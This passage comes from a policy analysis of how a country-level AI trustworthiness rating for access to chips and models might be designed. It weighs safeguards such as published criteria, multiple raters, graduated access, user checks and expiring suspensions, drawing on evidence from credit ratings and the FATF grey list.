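A cutoff would also become more dangerous if others used the rating for their own purposes. If suppliers, insurers and cloud companies all copied a passing score of 60, a country that fell from 60 to 59 would lose all of those services on the same day, whereas with separate cutoffs at 50, 60 and 70 it would lose only one. People who borrow a rating usually copy its cutoff too, as fund managers did with BBB-.

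Using the rating for more purposes could also trap more countries below the cutoff. In the earlier example, access added 10 points to a country's score, and about 19 of 190 countries were stuck on the side of the cutoff where they started. If cheaper insurance and easier research visits raised the gain to 15 points, about 28 would be stuck. These figures are invented, and they depend on access raising scores.

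The ceiling studies suggest that if a country's AI grade capped what any data centre there could receive, a downgrade would hurt the best-run operators most, because the worst-run would have had little access anyway. Such a cap would also give well-run companies less reason to spend money on security. The November 2026 licence rule already works somewhat like this, since a careful Malaysian-owned company needs the same licence as a careless one.

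Supplying governments are also likely to waive the grade requirement for some countries, as the ECB did for Greece. They might do so to keep an ally, or because their own companies' data centres needed the country's electricity. On the Greek precedent, a country with a waiver would have to keep the supplier satisfied on other matters, and the supplier could withdraw the waiver when it suited, even if the published grade had not changed.

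Taking an AI grade out of use would probably be harder than removing credit ratings from financial rules. Financial regulators had the Financial Stability Board to coordinate them and could build a substitute from market prices, public accounts and default records, yet they left most references to ratings in place. AI has no comparable body or data. Closing the rater would not remove the grade from contracts either. Under a contract that requires a passing grade, every country would then count as ungraded, and the parties would have to renegotiate or stop the service.

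## Design safeguards and the evidence for each

An AI grade would be hard to withdraw once it was part of rules and contracts, so its designers would need to build in protections before anyone used it. Some protections concern the rater, such as who pays it and whether it has to explain itself. Others concern how suppliers and governments use the grade. Credit ratings offer uneven evidence on most of these protections. The best evidence on how a country recovers from a bad grade comes from anti-money-laundering efforts.

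### Published criteria and reasons

A rater that publishes its criteria in advance and explains each grade against them has less room for favouritism. In credit, this has made bias easier to find. D'Agostino and Lennkh could separate Moody's judgement from its calculations only because Moody's had published its scorecard, and US Treasury officials found the $2 trillion error in S&P's 2011 figures within hours of seeing them. But openness has done little to prevent bias. The big three agencies publish their methods, and Fuchs and Gehring still found that they favoured the United States.

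De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests how a government could publish criteria without giving away secrets. American export rules have long published thresholds, such as the key length above which encryption software needs a licence, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. De Mooy is writing about the US government's review of new models, but publishing thresholds and keeping methods secret would also work for rating countries. A rater could announce that a country drops a grade if the share of its chips that inspectors cannot find exceeds a stated limit, and keep secret how it chooses which data centres to visit.

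Criteria also go out of date. De Mooy notes that a threshold based on the computing power used in training misses cheaper techniques that make a finished model more capable. A rater would have to revise its criteria often, and every revision would be a chance to move a favoured country over a rating threshold.

### Fixed dates, notice and a right of reply

The European Union adopted rules on the timing of sovereign ratings in 2013. Under *Article 8a Sovereign ratings*, published by the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, the rating dates that an agency announces each December must be Fridays, with a limit of three a year for governments that did not ask for a rating. Agencies must publish after the last EU market has closed and at least an hour before markets open, according to ESMA's *Timing of publication of sovereign ratings* (2023), so investors normally have a weekend to read the reasons before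 they can trade. Agencies must also review each government at least every six months, according to the German agency Scope Ratings (2025). The 2013 reform also requires an agency to give a government the main grounds for its rating at least one full working day before publication, so that the government can point out factual errors.

No study appears to have isolated the effect of these rules. Comparing the years before and after the rules would not help much, because the ECB had already calmed the bond markets in July 2012. The swings in Portuguese bonds before DBRS's October 2016 review suggest a drawback, since everybody knew the day the country might lose its last investment-grade rating.

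The evidence on letting governments reply is a little better. S&P corrected its debt projection for the United States after the Treasury objected, but did not change the grade. A day is enough time for a government to check a calculation, but not to answer an allegation that its customs officers take bribes.

Fixed dates also delay bad news. With three evenly spaced dates a year, an agency that learns something on a random day waits two months on average to act on it. Scope Ratings' *Publication Calendar 2026* (2025) notes that the rules let agencies depart from their dates where necessary. An AI rater would need the same exception, with a duty to explain each use of it.

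### Who pays the rater

A rater funded by fees from the countries it grades might inflate their ratings, and one funded by chip companies might protect those companies' best customers. Funding the rater through a levy on all sales of advanced chips, or through an endowment, would remove both incentives.

Evidence from credit ratings suggests that the temptations to bias ratings are real but moderate. Small governments were somewhat more likely to drop S&P after a downgrade. Agencies also rated countries slightly higher where their home banks had more at stake, though the banks may have chosen more creditworthy countries.

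A rater funded by a levy depends on the government that collects it. If Washington could stop the money, the rater would have reason to avoid offending Washington's allies. Funding the rater several years in advance would help, but it would still need governments to grant visas, allow inspections and share intelligence, and they could refuse. People can also trust a rater too much because it is independent, as they did with the American agencies in the 1930s.

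### Several raters with different evidence

Credit agencies made the same mistakes because they relied on the same data, so an AI scheme could divide the evidence among its raters. One rater might work from shipping and customs records, another from visits to data centres, and a third from model developers' reports of misuse. They could publish on the same day so none could copy another's grade.

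The rule for combining the grades matters as much as the number of raters. Suppose three raters each pass or fail a country, and each is independently wrong 10% of the time.

| Rule | A safe country fails | An unsafe country passes |
|---|---|---|
| One rater only | 10% | 10% |
| All three must pass it | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Two of the three must pass it | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| One pass is enough | 0.1% | 27.1% |

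Requiring two passes from the three raters greatly reduces both errors, but if the raters relied on the same report, every row would go back to 10%. It also stops one harsh rater from making its own forecast come true, the problem Manso found with using the lowest grade.

The cost would fall mainly on small countries, which would have to receive three teams of inspectors with the same few officials.

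### A public record of forecasts and outcomes

Outsiders know from S&P's published default record that its grades rank governments well but give late warning. Publishing such a record may not improve the rater, since the agencies warned late in East Asia and again in the euro area.

A rater of countries' AI trustworthiness should publish probabilities of specific events instead of letter grades, which are less exact. For example, it might give a country a 3% chance that, within a year, inspectors will confirm the loss of at least 1,000 advanced chips. Anyone could later check whether such losses were confirmed in about 3% of the cases given that figure.

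Two problems seen in the default records would remain. Inspectors find more where they look harder, so a fair log needs some random inspections, done at the same rate in every tier. Countries refused access also produce no evidence. Suppliers could choose a few countries just below the cutoff by lottery, admit them under close inspection, and compare them with those not chosen. This would provide the best possible evidence on whether access makes a country safer, but it would mean knowingly supplying some countries that had failed.

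### What a grade may trigger

Italy's spread fell after the ECB promised to ignore downgrades, which suggests that rules tied to a single grade can do harm. The evidence that replacing them with judgement works is weaker. Regulators left most references to ratings in place after 2010, and the ECB's waivers for Greece tracked the rescue negotiations, so relying on judgement can make the decisions political.

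Graduated access keeps a rule but removes the cliff. Take the country that would score 65 with access and 55 without it, and so stays trapped on whichever side of a cutoff of 60 it starts. Suppose instead that access rises steadily from nothing at a score of 40 to full access at 80, and that full access still adds 10 points. If b is the country's score without access, its score s settles where

s = b + 10 × (s − 40) / 40

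For b = 55 the only solution is s = 60, which brings half of full access. A country that starts with no access scores 55 at its first review and receives 37.5% of full access. That raises its score to 58.75, then to about 59.7, and onwards towards 60. A country that starts with full access scores 65 at its first review and then falls towards 60. If a scandal lowered a country's score by 6 points, the resulting loss of access would lower it further, until it settled at 52 with 30% access. The score would return to 60 once the scandal faded.

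The trap disappears whenever access rises gradually over a band of scores wider than the number of points that full access adds. Here the band is 40 points wide and full access adds 10 points. If access went from nothing to full between 57.5 and 62.5, a 5-point band, the country would again stay wherever it began.

This is arithmetic on invented scores. Evidence from sovereign credit supports it only partially. In Lengwiler and Orphanides' model, a government's costs rise far more when the ECB refuses its bonds as collateral than when the ECB applies a larger haircut to them.

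### Checking users instead of countries

The best-controlled evidence for this safeguard comes from studies of companies and banks whose credit ratings were capped at their government's rating. A country grade that capped the rating of every data centre in the country would hold back careful operators in much the same way.

The US government has already combined a country upgrade with checks on individual buyers. The United Arab Emirates moved to a more favourable export-control group in July 2026, but the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) shows that most buyers there still need a licence for advanced chips. Only government agencies and companies named on a list are exempt. Other companies can apply to join the list, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides case by case, considering their ability to comply and their track record.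 Two Emirati AI companies are on the list but must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again, so nationality still matters even where BIS assesses individual buyers.

Regulators can require user checks even in countries at the bottom of a rating scale. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, licences for certain chips going to China require the recipient to screen its customers, so that banned parties cannot use the chips remotely.

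Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows how such checks can fail. A supplier that checked its paperwork would have seen a customer in a trusted business centre, but the company allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region, as Ang reports. Indonesian officials who raided a subsidiary at the FBI's request found server racks with the processors missing, which suggests the chips were never installed there. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspectors.

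The case also shows why an assessment still has to cover the country. Only Indonesian officials could raid the site, and only Malaysian customs officers could check whether chips had left Malaysia again. User checks are therefore much less useful where the government will not help.

### Suspensions that expire

Credit rating agencies do not suspend access, so their record offers almost no evidence on emergency powers. The closest parallel is the watch notice, in which an agency announces a temporary doubt about a rating and explains the cause.

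De Mooy proposes a stricter rule for government review of new AI models. Each review would have a time limit, after which the developer could release the model unless officials named a legal power to keep restricting it and stated their grounds. Under a similar rule for countries, a suspension would lapse after, say, 30 days unless someone published reasons for renewing it.

A deadline does not by itself ensure an explanation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had suspended a rule that extended its controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies, and the suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) moved the end to 10 January 2027. The deadline forced a public decision, but the notice's background section lists the dates without explaining why BIS wanted two more months. The default was also the opposite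 of De Mooy's, because the restriction would have returned if BIS had done nothing.

### A route back, and the grey list

Credit rating agencies have no formal process for a downgraded government to regain its rating. The government improves its finances and waits, and Moody's has taken roughly a year to respond. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, has a more explicit process. Its assessors visit a country two or three times and mark its laws against 40 recommendations. They also mark how well its system works against 11 intended outcomes. An assessment often takes more than a year, and the country can contest the draft at a meeting of its peers. A country with serious gaps that agrees to fix them goes on the "grey list", and one that does not cooperate goes on a blacklist. FATF updates both lists three times a year.

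The grey list does not formally restrict transactions, but it costs countries money. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper, used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which had been on the list. They used a statistical method called the lasso to choose control variables from 2,842 candidates. Capital inflows were lower by 7.6% of GDP on average around a listing (95% confidence interval 4.6% to 10.5%). Flows and GDP are both quarterly figures, so a country with a yearly GDP of $100 billion would lose about $1.9 billion a quarter.

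That estimate is probably too high. Only a quarter of emerging and developing countries had a larger quarterly fall during the global financial crisis, and an ordinary listing probably does less damage than a bad quarter of that crisis. The estimate averages over three quarters on each side of the announcement, and it drops to 4.8% with one quarter on each side. Money also began leaving countries some quarters before the listing, so residents may have been reacting to the same problems as FATF. Earlier findings ranged from no clear effect to a fall of about 15% in bank inflows.

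Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in the Inter-American Development Bank paper *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, tried to separate the effect of the listing from the effect of what people already knew. They found that inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million a quarter for the same country. Part of the drop came at publication, which is hard to explain unless banks were responding to the list. Most important here, countries that left the list regained only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows, probably because foreign banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

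Lagarda and Verastegui say that their results do not address whether the list reduces money laundering. They cite work arguing that listing can trap poorer countries in cycles of superficial compliance. Kida and Paetzold note that FATF began to judge results as well as laws in 2012–13, so some countries that had left the list by passing laws could be listed again for not applying them.

An AI rater could copy the list of steps and the regular meetings. But completing published steps gets a country off the grey list without restoring all its lost business. Suppliers and insurers that dropped a country would need a reason to return, and a rater can give them only the new grade. The grey list also weakens the case for relying on the absence of triggers, since banks pulled back without any rule requiring it.

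### Where the safeguards conflict

Buyers can plan around published criteria. The November 2026 rule applies its size threshold to linked data centres combined. On the day it took effect, Morrison Foerster advised companies with several sites to check whether BIS might count them as one, and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This is ordinary legal advice, but a smuggler would ask the same questions. A secret threshold would be harder to plan around, but honest operators could not follow it. Random inspections help because a buyer who knows the criteria still does not know when inspectors will come.

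Publishing the reasons for a grade can also expose sources. If only three people knew about a smuggling route, a published account of it may identify the informant. De Mooy would allow narrow redactions for national security. A reviewer with clearance could read the full file and certify that the evidence supports the grade, but the rated government would still have to respond to evidence it could not see.

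Notice gives a country time to stockpile chips. Suppose a country buys 2,000 chips a month and learns that its access will end in three months. At its usual pace it would receive another 6,000, but if suppliers filled every order it could place, it might buy two years' supply, or 48,000. Capping orders at the usual level during the notice period would prevent most of this stockpiling, though chips already delivered could still disappear. Remote access is easier to handle because a customer cannot stockpile it and the supplier can end it in a day. A fair scheme could therefore give long notice for models on foreign servers and short notice for chips, with a freeze on extra orders.

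Each added level of access creates more incentive to smuggle chips from countries with more access to countries with less. With two levels, smuggling could be profitable between only one pair, but with five there are ten such pairs. Quotas also encourage buyers to split their orders, because a buyer who may order 1,000 chips without a licence can set up ten companies to order 10,000. Graduated access is much easier for models that stay on the supplier's servers, where the supplier can decide what each user gets.

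A working day's notice is too long if someone is stealing a model's weights tonight, so any scheme needs a fast route. Officials will be tempted to use it for ordinary cases because it is easier. A public log of emergency actions, with the reason for each and how long it lasted, would at least show whether the fast route had become routine. A wider objection is that agreed standards take too long, and RUSI proposes working in stages. Governments and companies would first agree on a shared vocabulary, published criteria for what triggers a review, and a minimum level of disclosure, leaving formal standards for later. That is sensible, but it depends on the government with the most power over access wanting to begin.

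### Who sets the tiers

RUSI asked who sets access tiers, on what published criteria, and with what recourse for those excluded. It mainly contrasts the European Union, whose AI Act gives the AI Office published powers to request information from developers and evaluate their models, with the United States, whose June 2026 order relied on a classified threshold. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the resulting framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and that it was unclear whether the framework stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

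The November rule made the first part of the question harder to answer. BIS published the rule but had not drafted it, so a country that wanted to contest its treatment would not know whom to persuade. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

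Recourse is the weakest part of every scheme so far. FATF lets a country argue its case before its peers. De Mooy wants developers to be able to appeal to a government authority other than the one that made the decision, but a foreign country has no such right in Washington. A company might sometimes act on the country's behalf. According to RUSI, Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. If the order came from the US, that promise would protect customers only if Microsoft did sue its own government and won.

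The fullest proposal comes from Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026), which predicts that the United States will sell allies weaker or more restricted versions of its best models. It proposes that Washington agree on a framework for allied access before improvised decisions create a lasting hierarchy. Allies would learn what determines the level of capability they receive, when Washington can restrict it, and what protects them from abrupt withdrawal. In return, allies with the best access would adopt common cybersecurity standards, report incidents, control who uses the models and limit transfers to others. Washington would withdraw access only in an emergency.

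The exchange is better than a one-sided grade because both parties have something to lose, but it has two problems. The first is that nobody would grade the United States, although its record in 2025 and 2026 is the reason allies want guarantees. A yearly account of every restriction Washington had imposed, with the notice and reasons it gave, would take very little effort and partly fill that gap. The second is that the duty to report incidents clashes with a rating that counts them. If a country drops a grade for reporting ten lost chips while its neighbour hides a hundred and keeps its grade, countries will stop reporting. The rater would have to treat incidents that governments disclose more leniently than those that inspectors find.

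### June and November 2026 with safeguards in place

Written reasons would have changed the course of the June order the most, because Anthropic could have started sooner on the filter that helped end the dispute. Graduated access might also have helped. The concern was hacking, so the government could have asked for stricter limits on security work and left the rest of the model running. Notice would have spared only Anthropic's American customers.

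An end date would probably have done less. A 14-day limit would have ended the controls on 26 June, when officials restored Mythos 5 to some American users, and a 30-day limit would have had no effect, because Lutnick withdrew the controls after 18 days. Safeguards on a country rater would have changed nothing, because the order took no account of countries' conduct. An agreement like the Chicago Policy Review's might have protected allies, though a secretary who believed a model was dangerous might have overridden it.

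The November rule is a better test, because it did single out countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) imposes a licence requirement on the five because of "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" and lets the Commerce Secretary add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. A duty to publish criteria and figures would have required BIS to show what the normal risk is and why these five exceed it. Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia might well have been listed anyway after Megaspeed, but Brazil's inclusion would have needed more explanation.

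A published procedure for leaving the list would also have helped. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system, but the rule's summary does not define tolerating evasion or give steps for leaving the list. Indonesia was listed even though it had raided Megaspeed's subsidiary at American request. The day after the announcement, Thailand's vice commerce minister promised closer scrutiny of data centres without knowing whether this would count towards removal.

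Checks on users would have changed who needed a licence. The rule exempts companies with American headquarters if someone files monthly reports on their chips. BIS could have offered that exemption to operators of any nationality that passed an inspection. Longer notice would have been a mistake for chips that were already being diverted. No safeguard would have changed the aim of keeping advanced computing from Chinese companies, so a country that hosts many of them would still have faced pressure.

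### Doing without a country rating

A supplier could stop grading countries and instead judge each buyer on its record, site and customers. There would be no cutoff for a country to fall below, no grade for insurers or immigration officers to borrow, and no raters to copy one another. The evidence from credit ratings and the grey list, where a published label moved money even when no rule required it, supports this option more than any other.

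A country grade may not save much work, though saving work is the main argument for having one. BIS estimated that upgrading the Emirates would spare exporters about 50 licence applications and 25 hours of paperwork a year. That estimate covers only one country and leaves out the time buyers spend waiting for licences, which may matter far more.

A stronger argument for publishing ratings is that governments sort countries with or without them, and unpublished judgements are harder to correct. The United States sorted countries in 2025 and 2026 without any published rating. When Portugal missed the top group, a published rating would have given it something to dispute.

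A rater could publish separate findings on each country, such as how many of the inspected chips were missing and whether inspectors could enter data centres without warning, without combining them into a letter grade. Officials would use these findings when deciding on a particular buyer. Contracts could not then require "BBB- or better", although they could still cite one of the figures. No evidence yet shows that a combined AI grade would predict anything, so publishing separate findings seems the better way to begin.

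### The safeguards ranked

The order below reflects how good the evidence is that each safeguard addresses a real failure and does what its designers intend.

| Rank | Safeguard | Best evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks on users and data centres | Companies and banks that their governments' ratings pulled down cut investment and lending | The studies measure the harm of country ceilings, not whether user checks catch smugglers |
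| 2 | Public log of forecasts | Default records revealed both the accuracy and the lateness of credit ratings | No sign that raters improved as a result |
| 3 | No automatic trigger | Italy's borrowing costs fell when the ECB stopped acting on downgrades | Other ECB decisions came at the same time; discretion became political in Greece |
| 4 | Published criteria and reasons | Outsiders found errors and unexplained judgement at S&P and Moody's | Home bias survived |
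| 5 | Several raters with different evidence | Agencies that shared data made the same mistakes | Nobody has tried dividing up the evidence |
| 6 | Graduated access | Large steps in collateral rules cost governments more than small ones in a model | Mostly theory |
| 7 | Published route back | Countries do leave the grey list | Only 40–70% of lost inflows return |
| 8 | Separate funding | Ratings were higher where home banks had more at stake | The banks may have chosen well |
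| 9 | Fixed dates, notice and reply | S&P corrected a figure after the Treasury objected | No study of the EU rules' effect |
| 10 | Suspensions with reasons and an end date | One dated American suspension led to a public decision | No evidence from credit |

Ranking the safeguards by usefulness would change their order. Written reasons and a dated suspension require little effort and would have addressed the most obvious faults of the June order, but dated suspensions rank last because credit agencies never needed them. Graduated access would help the countries nearest a cutoff more than any other safeguard would, but nobody has tested it on real countries.
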